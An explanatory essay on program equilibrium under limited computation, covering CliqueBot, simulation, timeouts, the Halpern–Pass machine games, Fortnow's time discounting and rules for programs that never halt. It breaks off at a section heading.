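# Reading an opponent's program on a limited computing budget: costly computation, timeouts and program equilibrium

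## Why having the source code is not the same as knowing the move

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each decide, once and without seeing the other's decision, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below, with player 1's listed first, come from *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008).

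| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gets player 1 exactly 1 more in either case, and the same is true for player 2. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player gains by switching alone, yet both players prefer mutual cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the same point with caps. Bill has a blue cap and would like a red one, Rose has a red cap and would like a blue one, and each prefers two caps to one. Both gain from a swap, but each does better still by keeping their own cap and receiving the other's.

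Handing the decision to a program does not help if the programs can't read each other, because choosing a program is then equivalent to choosing a move. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld gives the example of a program that loops ten times and then cooperates. If the player submitted a program that defects instead, the opponent's program would receive the same input and output the same move, so the player's payoff would rise by 1.

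### Letting the programs read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other's source code as input and outputs a move. If the players submit programs p₁ and p₂, the moves are p₁(p₂) and p₂(p₁), and the original game determines the payoffs from those moves. A program equilibrium is a pair of submitted programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. The term comes from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), though *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces such games back to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Tennenholtz builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions for a computer to carry out and a file that another program can read.

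The simplest use of this double nature is a program that cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot. When both players submit it, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot defects and the player who changed gets at most 1. Neither player gains by changing, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium outcome of a game played only once. CliqueBot needs its own text for the comparison. The rules can supply it, or the programmer can write a quine, a program that reproduces its own source code.

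Readable code makes cooperation possible in equilibrium, but mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove that any equilibrium in fixed moves of the original game remains one when the players submit programs that always play those moves.

Text comparison can also sustain unequal bargains. Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria can deliver any payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, provided that each player gets at least the minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other player can force on someone who responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the minimax payoff is 1. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives the example of one program that always cooperates and another that cooperates 60% of the time. The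 steady cooperator averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the other player averages 3.4. If either player changes the agreed text, the other's program is certain to defect, and the player who made the change gets at most 1.

CliqueBot compares its opponent's source code with its own without working out what that code does. Two CliqueBots therefore defect on each other if one copy contains an extra space, or if its rule is reworded as "if the texts differ, defect, else cooperate". For this reason, Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, judges the equilibrium fragile and unlikely to arise in practice. Comparing behaviour would be preferable, but van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in a later paper also titled *Program Equilibrium*, point out that while comparing texts is computationally simple, a general test for whether two programs behave alike is unrealistic in any real programming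 language.

Searching an opponent's code for telltale phrases is not a reliable way to predict its move. In a conversation with Filan, Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs searched the opponent's code for particular words. As far as he remembered, the winner contained those words but still defected.

### Two obstacles to predicting behaviour

A program that does more than match texts has to determine what the opponent's instructions will produce. Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no program can do this in general, even for the most basic question of whether a given program ever stops. If a perfect checker existed, we could write a program, Contrary, that takes a program's text and uses the checker to determine whether that program halts when given its own text as input. Contrary would then loop forever if the answer was "halts" and stop at once if the answer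 was "never halts". If Contrary were run on its own text, the checker's answer about that run would be wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

The halting result also applies to predicting moves. For any program q, we can write a player that first runs q and then cooperates. This player cooperates exactly when q halts, so a method that could always tell whether an opponent will cooperate would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

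With a time limit, a player can find out whether a program outputs a move within 2,000 steps by running it for 2,000 steps, but there is no general shortcut. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider checkers that may answer "don't know" but are never wrong. They have AI systems in mind, but the argument applies to any deterministic checker. For every time limit T, they construct a program that does not halt within T steps, but about which the checker must answer "don't know" if the checker runs for at most T − c steps, where c is a small constant.

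The construction adds a time limit to Contrary. The program runs the checker on itself with the limit T. If the checker returns "does not halt within T steps", the program halts at once; otherwise it loops forever. Suppose T is 2,000 and the checker returns "does not halt" after 900 steps. The program then halts a few steps later, well before step 2,000, so the checker was wrong. Returning "halts" would also be wrong, because the program would then loop, so the only answer left is "don't know".

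Someone who assumes that the checker never errs can settle this case in a few lines. The program halts only if the checker predicts that it will not halt in time, and that prediction must be true, so the program does not halt in time. The theorem concerns the worst case. It rules out a fast method that works on every opponent, but short proofs still exist about many opponents.

Tennenholtz avoids the halting problem by allowing only programs without loops, which always halt. Researchers whose models allow arbitrary programs must decide how to handle the move or payoff of a program that never halts. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), for example, suggests treating it as a defector, while Cooper and colleagues leave the payoff undefined.

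The other obstacle arises even with ordinary opponents. Consider a program, Mimic, that runs the opponent's program on Mimic's own text and outputs the resulting move. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. This policy is appealing because it rewards cooperation and never cooperates with a defector, but two Mimics playing each other never produce a move. The first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on, so no run ever reaches an output.

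It is easy to see that the pair will never finish, so undecidability is not the cause. Neither program is defective on its own. Oesterheld observed to Filan that simulation would work if the players moved in turn. If the first player has already submitted a Mimic, the second gets 3 by submitting a program that always cooperates and 1 by submitting one that defects. The problem arises when both players submit simulators at once. The chain of simulations can end only if some run outputs a move without waiting for the simulation below it to finish.

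### What a step budget hides

A step budget, the largest number of computation steps a program may take before it must move, guarantees that the computation ends. It also means that a program may have to move without knowing what its opponent will do. For example, suppose an inspector that can run its opponent for 1,000 steps meets three programs.

| Opponent | Behaviour | Observation after 1,000 steps | Observation after 2,000 steps |
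|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Cooperator | Cooperates at step 10 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Slow Cooperator | Cooperates at step 2,000 | No move yet | Cooperates |
| Slow Defector | Defects at step 2,000 | No move yet | Defects |

The inspector can tell Fast Cooperator from the other programs, but it can't tell Slow Cooperator from Slow Defector because its budget runs out before either inspection produces an answer. A deterministic inspector must make the same move after either timeout, since it observes the same thing in both cases. Cooperating after a timeout yields 3 against Slow Cooperator and 0 against Slow Defector, while defecting yields 4 and 1, respectively.

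The example assumes that the inspector only runs code. If Slow Defector consists of a counting loop followed by an instruction to defect, an inspector that reads the text may spot the move long before step 2,000. But reading is also limited by a budget. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will defect. They match it against an opponent whose entire code is an instruction to defect, and the program can see all of that code whatever the value of k. With k = 10, no proof fits within the limit, so the program cooperates; in the running example, it would get nothing and the opponent would get 4. With k equal to a billion, or around 200,000 pages, the proof fits easily and both defect.

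### Caps, charges, discounts and fees

A hard cap is only one way to model limited computation, and the choice matters. Suppose an inspector needs 2,000 steps to determine that Slow Cooperator will cooperate, and that mutual cooperation then yields a payoff of 3 before any deduction for computation.

- Under a hard cap of 1,000 steps, the discovery is out of reach, however valuable it would be. Steps below the cap are free.
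- A charge subtracted from the payoff makes every step cost the same amount. At 0.001 a step, the inspection costs 2 and leaves 1, no better than mutual defection without any inspection.
- A discount multiplies the payoff by some number δ between 0 and 1 for each step. With δ = 0.9999, the 2,000 steps shrink 3 to about 2.46.
- A fixed fee buys the opponent's move outright. At 0.5, the inspector keeps 2.5, whether the opponent takes ten steps or ten million.

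Fortnow prefers the discount to the cap because it is more realistic. Under a hard limit of an hour, we would be happy with an answer after 60 minutes and miserable with one after 61, and few people's preferences change that abruptly. The discount is also convenient because another r steps multiply the remaining value by δʳ, regardless of how many steps came before. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹², at which inspecting Slow Cooperator would reduce the payoff by about six billionths of a point, so a model can include a discount that matters only for very long computations. The fixed fee is the simplest to analyse, but it cannot represent the difference between clear code and obscure code. Under a charge, a discount or a fee, a player may stay ignorant because computing the answer would reduce its payoff by more than the knowledge is worth, and these reductions can change which pairs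 of programs are in equilibrium.

A cap also needs a rule for programs that exceed it. In the examples above, the inspector stops and plays its fallback action. A tournament that Filan entered had a harsher rule. Players submitted short JavaScript programs, and the organisers disqualified any that ran too long.

### Ignorance that the opponent can arrange

A timeout resembles the uncertainty of a card game, where a player does not know the other's hand, but the resemblance is misleading. No shuffle has taken place. Once both players have submitted deterministic programs, the two texts fix both moves, and an inspector with 2,000 steps finds that Slow Defector defects every single time. Repeating the 1,000-step inspection yields nothing new, whereas repeated readings of a noisy instrument would gradually reveal the answer. If the inspector's designer puts the chance of cooperation after a timeout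 at one half, that figure expresses a guess about what sort of people submit slow programs. (Some models let programs randomise as they run, and there part of the uncertainty really is chance.)

Whoever submits a program also chooses how slow it is. Duclaux and colleagues use a transparency map, a function from the opponent's program to the information the inspecting program receives. When the inspector has a step budget, the opponent can choose a program based on what the inspector will learn from it. If the inspector cooperates both when it observes cooperation and when it times out, Fast Cooperator and Slow Cooperator each earn the opponent 3, while Slow Defector earns 4, so the opponent gains by submitting a slow program that defects. If the inspector instead defects after a timeout, Fast Cooperator still earns 3, but Slow Cooperator earns 0 and Slow Defector earns 1. Fast Cooperator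 is then the best of the three because the inspector can see that it cooperates.

Critch and colleagues find the same incentive in a program that defects unless it can prove, within its length limit, that the opponent will cooperate. Such a program defects against an opponent written in "spaghetti code", too tangled for the proof search to analyse, even if that opponent would have cooperated. The opponent's author therefore has to write code that cooperates and can be proved to cooperate within the limit.

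## Putting a price on computation

In the 1980s, economists began to model limits on players' computation in two ways. In 1985 Abraham Neyman restricted the size of the machines that players may use, and showed that this can support cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, allowed machines of any finite size but assumed that each player prefers, among the machines that maximise its average payoff, the one with the fewest states. The number of states, or internal conditions a machine can be in, measures how much the machine can remember.

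Work that draws on cryptography still commonly restricts which machines players can use. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025), for example, admits only polynomial-time machines, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, instead extended Rubinstein's idea of making complexity costly. They replaced his simple automata with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, and let the cost depend on the input as well as the machine, because the same program may finish quickly on one input and run for years on another.

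### The machine game

A machine game has four ingredients.

- Each player has a type, a string of bits containing that player's private information, such as a hand of cards. Nature draws the types from a probability distribution that every player knows.
- Each player chooses a machine from a permitted set. The machine receives its player's type and as many random bits as it asks for, and outputs a move. If it never stops, its output counts as a special symbol, ω.
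- A complexity function C assigns a whole number to each machine running on a given type with given random bits.
- A utility function u converts the types, the moves and the complexities into a payoff for each player.

Suppose two players choose machines M₁ and M₂. Player 1's expected utility U₁(M₁, M₂) is the average of u₁ over the types nature might draw and the random bits the machines might use. The pair is a Nash equilibrium if U₁(M₁, M₂) ≥ U₁(M₁′, M₂) for every permitted machine M₁′, and the same holds for player 2.

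The complexity function can count computation steps, memory, the length of the program or the amount of input read. It can also represent the trouble of replacing a familiar machine with a new one. Since utility may depend on complexity in any way, the model can represent all the schemes in the previous section. For example, a hard cap is an enormous penalty for running beyond T steps. A player's utility may also depend on the other machine's complexity. Halpern and Pass (2019), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, mention the quiz show *Jeopardy*, where a contestant who thinks for longer is more likely to be right but may lose the race to the buzzer.

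### A question not worth answering

The simplest machine game has one player, who receives a random odd number between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹ and may declare it prime, declare it composite or play safe. The payoff is 2 for a correct declaration, −1000 for a wrong one and 1 for playing safe. Outputting a fixed answer takes one unit of time and leaves the payoff unchanged, while any computation of two units or more reduces it by 2. Testing whether a number of this size is prime always takes more than two units.

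| Machine | Average payoff before the charge | Charge | Average payoff after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the number, then answers | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Always answers "composite" | about −27 | 0 | about −27 |
| Always plays safe | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The middle row is so bad because about one in 35 odd numbers of this size is prime, and the player loses 1000 on each one. If computation were free, the player should test the number, however large, but with the charge the player should play safe.

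In an ordinary game, a strategy that is best on average is also best for each type that can occur, but this is not true in the primality game. If the number happens to be composite, the machine that always answers "composite" earns 2 with no deduction for computation, which is more than playing safe earns. But a player would have good reason to choose that machine only if they already knew the answer. Halpern and Pass therefore judge machines by their expected utility before the type is drawn. To model someone who has seen the number but still doesn't know whether it is prime, they add two states of nature, "prime" and "composite", and give each a probability, even though the number already determines which one is true.

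Opponents' programs raise the same difficulty. The good reply to Slow Defector that uses the least computation is a program that defects immediately, without inspecting its opponent. This doesn't help a designer who would have to run Slow Defector for 2,000 steps to learn that it is the right reply.

### How a charge can remove every equilibrium

In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1 and a draw gives both players 0. The ordinary game has one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose each move with probability one third. Halpern and Pass turn it into a machine game by subtracting 1 from a player's payoff for using a machine that always makes the same move and 2 for using one that randomises. Two players who randomise evenly now expect 0 − 2 = −2 each. If one of them switches to a machine that always plays rock, that player's expected payoff before the deduction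 is still 0, because the opponent still randomises evenly, but the deduction falls to 1, so the player expects −1.

No other pair of machines is an equilibrium either, so the game has none. A randomising machine's expected result is an average of the results of the fixed moves it chooses among, so at least one of those moves does as well against the same opponent and has a lower computation cost. Both machines in an equilibrium would therefore have to make fixed moves. But if two fixed moves draw, either player gains by switching to the move that beats the other, and if one of them wins, the loser gains by switching.

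The argument works for any positive extra charge ε on randomising, but it matters less when ε is small. When both players randomise evenly, a player who switches to a fixed move gains exactly ε, so the pair of strategies is an ε-Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. If ε is very small, a modeller might reasonably treat the old equilibrium as still holding.

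Halpern and Pass also describe a version with no direct charge for randomness, in which the first 10,000 steps are free and later steps cost something. A machine with a fair coin cannot produce a probability of exactly one third within a fixed number of tosses, because after T tosses every probability is a whole number divided by 2ᵀ. It could toss twice, play rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, scissors on tails then heads, and start again on two tails. This gives exact thirds, but some runs last beyond any limit, so a player would again do better by switching to a fixed move. The failure is tiny in this case, because a machine that plays rock after 10,000 tails in a row is so close to even that no opponent could exploit the difference in practice.

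Halpern and Pass restore equilibrium by making randomisation free. They take a game with a finite set of types, a finite list of deterministic machines, and probabilities and payoffs that a program can compute. Each player submits a machine that draws one entry from the list at random and runs it, and they charge the player only for the machine drawn. Every such game has a Nash equilibrium.

The proof treats each machine on the list as a single move in an ordinary finite game whose payoffs already include the charges. By John Nash's theorem, that game has an equilibrium in which the players randomise over the list. The proof must also show that a machine can do the randomising, since an equilibrium may require irrational probabilities. The equilibrium conditions are polynomial inequalities with computable coefficients. By a theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg, if such inequalities have a solution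 in the real numbers, they also have one in the computable numbers, which a program can approximate to any precision. The machine generates random binary digits until they determine which machine on the list to run. This takes a finite time with probability 1, but there is no fixed limit on how long, and the proof assumes that the machine is not charged for that time.

For readers who find free coin-tossing implausible, Halpern and Pass offer another interpretation of the theorem, based on a suggestion from the game theorist Robert Aumann. Each player uses a deterministic machine, and the probabilities describe the other player's beliefs about which machine it is.

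### A hard cap has the same effect

Replacing charges with a limit of T steps for every player does not avoid the problem, as Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2018) show in *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*. Alice and Bob play a two-phase, zero-sum game, so whatever one wins the other loses. They first play Matching Pennies, in which each player's machine outputs a bit, and Alice wins 1 if the bits match while Bob wins 1 if they differ. Each machine then uses its remaining steps to print as many characters as it can, and the player whose machine prints more wins another 1.

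When T = 10, a machine with its bit written into the program outputs it in one step and prints nine characters. A machine that generates a random bit needs at least one more step, so it prints at most eight. If Alice's machine randomises, she could replace it with one that outputs the best fixed reply to Bob's strategy and prints nine characters. The new machine does at least as well in Matching Pennies. If Bob was already printing nine, the change turns Alice's lost bonus into a tie. If Bob was printing fewer, at least one of the two gains by switching to a machine that prints nine. Randomising machines therefore cannot be in equilibrium. Two fixed-bit machines cannot be either, because whoever is losing Matching Pennies would change their bit.

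The cap penalizes randomness even though the payoffs include no charge for it, because each step spent on a random bit leaves one fewer for printing. The result is stronger than the one for rock-paper-scissors with a small charge. Halpern and colleagues show that there is no ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε below 1, so some player can always gain at least as much as the whole printing bonus. Allowing only finitely many machines does not help, because Nash's theorem also requires that players can mix their moves freely. Here a player who mixes two machines has to spend steps on the mixing, and the mixture may be worse than either machine alone.

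The same work includes a computational arms race. Players receive a series of increasingly hard puzzles built from one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and the player who solves more puzzles wins. Every machine must run in polynomial time, but for any such machine there is another polynomial-time machine that runs longer and solves more puzzles. If sufficiently strong one-way functions exist, which mathematicians have long assumed without proof, this game has no equilibrium, not even an approximate one. The conference version, Halpern, Pass and Reichman's *On the existence of Nash Equilibrium in games with resource-bounded players* (2019), adds that games of this kind always have an ε-Nash equilibrium if players may use arbitrary Turing machines, so the limit on computation is what prevents one. *Will AI Trade?* (2025), a study of trading between computationally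 limited AI agents, likewise finds that Matching Pennies no longer has an equilibrium when agents may choose to use less than their full computing power.

### How a charge for memory can support cooperation

Charging for computation can also create equilibria. Halpern and Pass's best example is the Prisoner's Dilemma played for a known number of rounds, N. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and −3 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −5. The conditions below depend on these payoffs, so they do not apply unchanged to the running example.

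Without charges for computation, the only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round. Both players defect in the last round because no one can punish them afterward. Cooperating in the round before therefore can't bring later cooperation, so they defect there too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Yet people in experiments often cooperate, and the strategy tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, did very well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments.

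Tit for tat needs no memory in this model, because the machine receives the opponent's last move as a signal at the start of each round. Halpern and Pass subtract at least α from the payoff of any machine that does use memory. They also multiply the payoff in round m by δᵐ, with δ between 0.5 and 1. This δ is separate from the time discount on computation steps. If N is greater than 2 and α ≥ 2δᴺ, then both players submitting tit for tat is a Nash equilibrium.

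Without a charge for memory, the best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. Defecting gains 5 − 3 = 2 in round N, worth 2δᴺ after discounting. But a machine needs memory to count the rounds, so defecting is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the charge for that memory. With δ = 0.95, the gain is about 1.2 in a ten-round game and about 0.012 in a 100-round game, where a very small charge is enough to prevent defection. For any positive charge, tit for tat is an equilibrium if the game is long enough.

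A player might also try a machine that doesn't count. Defecting for the first time in some earlier round k gains 2δᵏ, but tit for tat then retaliates, and the loss in the next round is at least 6δᵏ⁺¹. This is a bad trade whenever δ exceeds one third. The remaining possibility is to defect at random and hope that the first defection falls in the last round. A memoryless machine can't tell the last round from the one before, so it is at least as likely to defect for the first time too early. If p is the probability that its first defection comes in round N, its expected gain is at most

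p[2δᴺ − (6δᴺ − 2δᴺ⁻¹)] = pδᴺ⁻¹(2 − 4δ),

which is negative when δ is above 0.5.

If only one player pays for memory, that player still submits tit for tat, while the other counts the rounds and defects in the last one. Halpern and Pass suggest testing the explanation by giving players a counter that shows how many rounds remain, like the lap counters used in competitive swimming. If players then cooperate less near the end, the cost of keeping count was probably part of the reason they cooperated before.

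The effect of charging for computation depends heavily on what is charged for. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma is repeated forever and players are charged for every state of their machines. Without charges, players can sustain cooperation with grim trigger, a familiar strategy that cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, point out that this fails at any positive charge. Two grim triggers never use their punishment states, so either player can delete that state, always cooperate, and get the same payoff from the game with a smaller charge. The other player would then do better by defecting.

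Players can sustain cooperation by starting in the punishment state. In the simplest version, a two-state machine defects in round 1, moves to cooperation if its opponent also defected, and returns to the opening state if the opponent ever defects later. With the running example's payoffs and a charge of λ per state, two such machines average 3 − 2λ each. A player who switches to a one-state machine that always defects meets defection and cooperation in alternate rounds and averages (1 + 4)/2 − λ = 2.5 − λ. A player who switches to constant cooperation never gets past the opponent's opening state and earns 0 in every round. The pair is therefore an equilibrium as long as 3 − 2λ ≥ 2.5 − λ, or λ ≤ 0.5. Muhammad and Joseph prove that no machines can sustain mutual cooperation in a Nash equilibrium at a higher charge.

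The equilibrium depends on players choosing their machines only once. Rubinstein required a machine to remain the best choice at every stage of play. The opening state is no longer needed after round 1, so a player who could reconsider would drop it, and cooperation would unravel as it did with grim trigger.

### A sequence too costly to predict

Costs can also make it pointless to try to outguess an opponent. In a game based on tennis serves, player 1 chooses a bit in each of ℓ rounds, and player 2 either tries to guess it or passes. A correct guess gives player 2 a point and takes one from player 1, a wrong guess does the reverse, and a pass leaves both scores unchanged. Tossing a fresh coin every round would make player 1's bits unpredictable, but player 1 incurs a penalty larger than ℓ for using more than a small number, ℓ₀, of random bits.

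Player 1 can get round this with a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic function that expands a short random seed into a long sequence. Someone with unlimited steps could predict the sequence by trying every possible seed and seeing which ones fit the bits so far. The generator guarantees that no machine within a given bound on size and running time can guess the next bit with probability above ½ + ε.

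Player 2 pays nothing for always passing, a fee of εℓ + 1 for guessing with a machine inside the bound, and more than ℓ for using a machine outside it. A bounded machine guesses right with probability at most ½ + ε, so its expected gain is at most 2ε a round, or 2εℓ over the game. The fee is at least this large as long as εℓ is no more than 1. With 1,000 rounds and ε = 0.0001, guessing gains at most 0.2 on average and costs 1.1. A machine outside the bound might guess every bit correctly, but it could win at most ℓ, which is less than its fee. So player 1 submits the generator, player 2 submits a machine that always passes, and neither gains by switching.

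Halpern and Pass use this to explain why professional tennis players can switch sides too often to be truly random without being exploited: a receiver would have to give up some concentration to use the pattern. This explanation is only plausible, since nobody measured how much concentration it would take. The model fits one program facing another more exactly. Even player 1's source code would not help player 2, because the guarantee covers machines with the generator's algorithm built in. The code does not contain the seed, which player 1's machine draws only when it runs.

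### Adding the opponent's code

The machines in a machine game receive types rather than each other's source code, so it is not yet a program game. A modeller cannot simply treat the opponent's code as a type, because nature draws types from a fixed distribution before the machines run, whereas the opponent chooses its code. Halpern and Pass extend the model to let machines exchange messages, but a machine could send the text of a program other than its own.

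The natural fix is to give M₁ the text of M₂ as an additional input and let the complexity function depend on that text. Player 1's move becomes M₁(t₁, M₂), and its complexity becomes C₁(M₁, t₁, M₂). A player who changes machines then changes its own move and the input to the opponent's machine, which may also change the opponent's move and complexity.

Whether cooperation survives a charge for computation depends on the programs the players submit. Suppose that comparing two texts costs c and a fixed move costs nothing. Two CliqueBots get 3 − c each. Their defecting branch never runs, much like grim trigger's punishment state, but a player who deletes it changes the text and gets at most 1. The pair therefore remains an equilibrium as long as c is no more than 2. Now suppose both players submit a program that works out, at a cost of c, what its opponent will do and cooperates if the opponent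 will. Either player could save c and still get 3 by switching to a program that always cooperates, so this pair is not an equilibrium for any positive c.

In Vartiainen's model (*Program equilibria and complexity*, 2007), players choose finite automata that read each other's code, and each player's payoff is the result of the game minus a cost that rises with the automaton's number of states. Without this cost, Matching Pennies has no equilibrium, because for any finite list of opposing automata, some larger automaton can read which one it faces and beat it. If the cost grows without limit as automata get larger, only finitely many are worth considering, and an equilibrium exists. As the cost per unit of complexity shrinks towards zero, Vartiainen finds that both players' payoffs approach −1, the same as losing every time. Since the wins and losses in Matching Pennies cancel out, the two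 players' complexity costs must total about 2, so their automata must keep getting larger as the cost per unit falls. In a game where both players want to coordinate, the payoff in the best symmetric equilibrium approaches the full 1 as the cost shrinks.

Halpern and Pass also leave out the cost of working out which machine is best. They assume that players already know, from experience or analysis, how every machine behaves and what it costs to run. This is reasonable for a routine task, but much less so for someone writing a program to face unfamiliar opponents, where choosing the program may be the hardest computation of all. Halpern and Pass suggest starting each player with a few machines it understands, one of which "thinks" and may produce further machines to choose from, but they had not developed this idea. It would also require a new account of optimal choice for a player who has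 not yet computed the probabilities and payoffs.

### Can the right costs explain anything?

In any ordinary game, a modeller who picks the costs of computation can justify any strategies that a program can carry out. If every other strategy is costly enough, the chosen ones become the best available, whatever anyone else does. Halpern and Pass prove this themselves and state the criticism that their framework seems useless for describing behaviour, because it can rationalise all of it, and useless for giving advice, because sometimes there is no equilibrium to recommend.

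On advice, they reply that an ε-Nash equilibrium always exists for some ε, that broad classes of games have exact equilibria, and that the framework has proved useful in analysing cryptographic protocols. The first point is weak on its own. In the capped game with the printing bonus, ε must be at least 1, so the advice may leave a player worse off than necessary by the full bonus.

On description, they reply that people do keep using strategies they know to be inferior because switching is a nuisance, so a switching cost captures something real. That is true, but it does not show that any particular cost is the right one. A better defence is that the assumptions in their best examples are simple and can be checked independently. The tit-for-tat result needs only a small cost for memory, and the experiment with the round counter could provide evidence against it. A modeller explains behaviour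 only by fixing the cost first and then deriving the behaviour, rather than choosing the cost to fit it.

### Discounting the time instead

*Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) leaves the modeller less freedom. It discounts each player's payoff according to the number of steps that player's own machine takes. The discount factors can differ between players to represent different computers. If both players' payoffs halve after a second, a player whose computer performs 10¹² operations a second loses far less per operation than one whose computer performs 10⁶, and so can run a much longer computation for the same loss. Fortnow's earlier model applied a single discount to programs that read each other's code, but this one leaves out code-reading and concentrates on how computing time reduces payoffs.

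Since computers keep getting faster, Fortnow and Santhanam look for a uniform equilibrium: a pair of machines such that, as both multipliers approach 1, the gain from switching to any other fixed machine disappears. Every Nash equilibrium of a finite game carries over to this setting with the same payoffs in the limit. Discounting also creates equilibria in some infinite games that had none. In the Largest Integer game, the player who names the larger number gets 100, and a tie gives each player 50. This game normally has no equilibrium, since anyone can name a larger number. In the discounted version's equilibrium, both players spend so long producing enormous numbers that their payoffs fall to zero. This loss ends the arms race, which never ends in the polynomial-time game because extra steps within the limit carry no penalty. More generally, a uniform equilibrium exists whenever the payoffs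 are bounded and computable and each player's possible moves can be listed one by one. The result fails if naming the number i gives a payoff of 2ⁱ, because the payoffs are then unbounded.

Fortnow and Santhanam's main example is a game in which Alice sends Bob a whole number and Bob tries to factor it. The winner gets 2 and the loser 1. In ordinary game theory Bob always wins, since he can factor any number given enough time. In the discounted game the outcome depends on how hard factoring is. If it is easy on average, and Bob's computer is sufficiently faster than Alice's, Bob gets 2 in every uniform equilibrium. If it is hard on average, there is a uniform equilibrium in which Alice sends a long random number, Bob gives up at once and Alice gets 2. In another, Alice sends the number 2 and Bob wins, but they argue that Alice, who moves first, would choose the equilibrium that favours her.

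They directly penalize only computation time, which leaves a loophole. Bob could submit a machine with a built-in table of every number Alice might send and its factors. The machine would answer quickly, but its program would be exponentially large. Uniform equilibrium closes the loophole indirectly because it considers only alternative machines that stay the same as the discount changes, and Bob's table would have to keep growing. In Halpern and Pass's framework, the modeller could penalize program length directly.

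A discount also treats losses differently from a charge. A charge for every step always gives a player a reason to finish sooner. A discount multiplies a loss of 3 by a number below 1, which makes the loss smaller, so a player who expects to lose has a reason to delay. Fortnow and Santhanam avoid this by using only positive payoffs, and they give a payoff of 0 to a player whose machine never halts. If the other machine halts, its player gets the highest payoff its move could have earned, discounted for the time it took. In the running example, a player who cooperates with a defector already gets 0, so that player loses nothing by submitting a program that never halts.

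## Deciding what happens when a program does not stop

When two Mimics play each other, neither outputs a move, so the payoff table of the Prisoner's Dilemma has no entry for them. A model that allows such programs needs an extra rule for what happens when a program does not halt. Players know the rule when they choose their programs, so a player may deliberately threaten not to halt or try to make the opponent's program hang.

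### Keeping nonhalting programs out

Tennenholtz rules out programs that never stop by restricting the programming language. A program can store a move in a variable, branch on a condition, carry out a move and stop. The language has no instruction for repeating a step or running another program, so anyone can confirm that a program halts by checking that every branch reaches a move. Conditions can only test whether two things are equal, such as the two players' texts, so in a two-player game all a program can learn about its opponent's text is whether it matches its own. That is enough for CliqueBot and for Tennenholtz's theorem, but nobody could write Mimic in this language.

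Tennenholtz would accept a richer language if every program reached a move whatever programs the other players submitted. No general procedure can check this condition in a language with loops. Tennenholtz suggests giving a player whose program fails the condition a lower payoff than in any ordinary outcome, and giving everyone else a higher one. (One of the printed inequalities is reversed, but the wording is clear.) The penalty depends only on the program itself, so a player whose program would loop against one unlikely opponent is penalized even in a game where it halts.

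A less restrictive approach admits only programs that halt against one another. Duclaux and colleagues assume a finite set in which every program outputs a move against every member, including itself. This excludes Mimic, but the modeller sometimes has to choose which other programs to leave out. For example, a version of Mimic might first check whether the opponent's text is identical to its own and cooperate if it is. This program halts against itself, and so does a second version with an extra space in its text. If the two versions meet, both checks fail and each simulates the other forever, so the set can contain either version but not both.

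Cooper and colleagues let players submit any program but leave the payoffs undefined if the programs fail to halt against each other. When checking whether a player could gain by switching, they consider only programs that would still halt. On its own, this rule would let one player block the other's alternatives. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's, defects if the simulation cooperates, and loops forever if the simulation defects. Player 2 submits a program that always cooperates and gets 0. Player 2 would do better by defecting in the ordinary game, but here player 1's program would then never halt, so the switch does not count. Player 1 already gets 4, the highest possible payoff, so the pair qualifies as an equilibrium.

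Cooper and colleagues rule this out when they turn to simulation-based programs in general. They require that the programs still halt whenever one player switches to a program that halts on every input where the original did. A program that always defects is one such program for player 2, so player 1's program fails this requirement.

### Treating silence as a move

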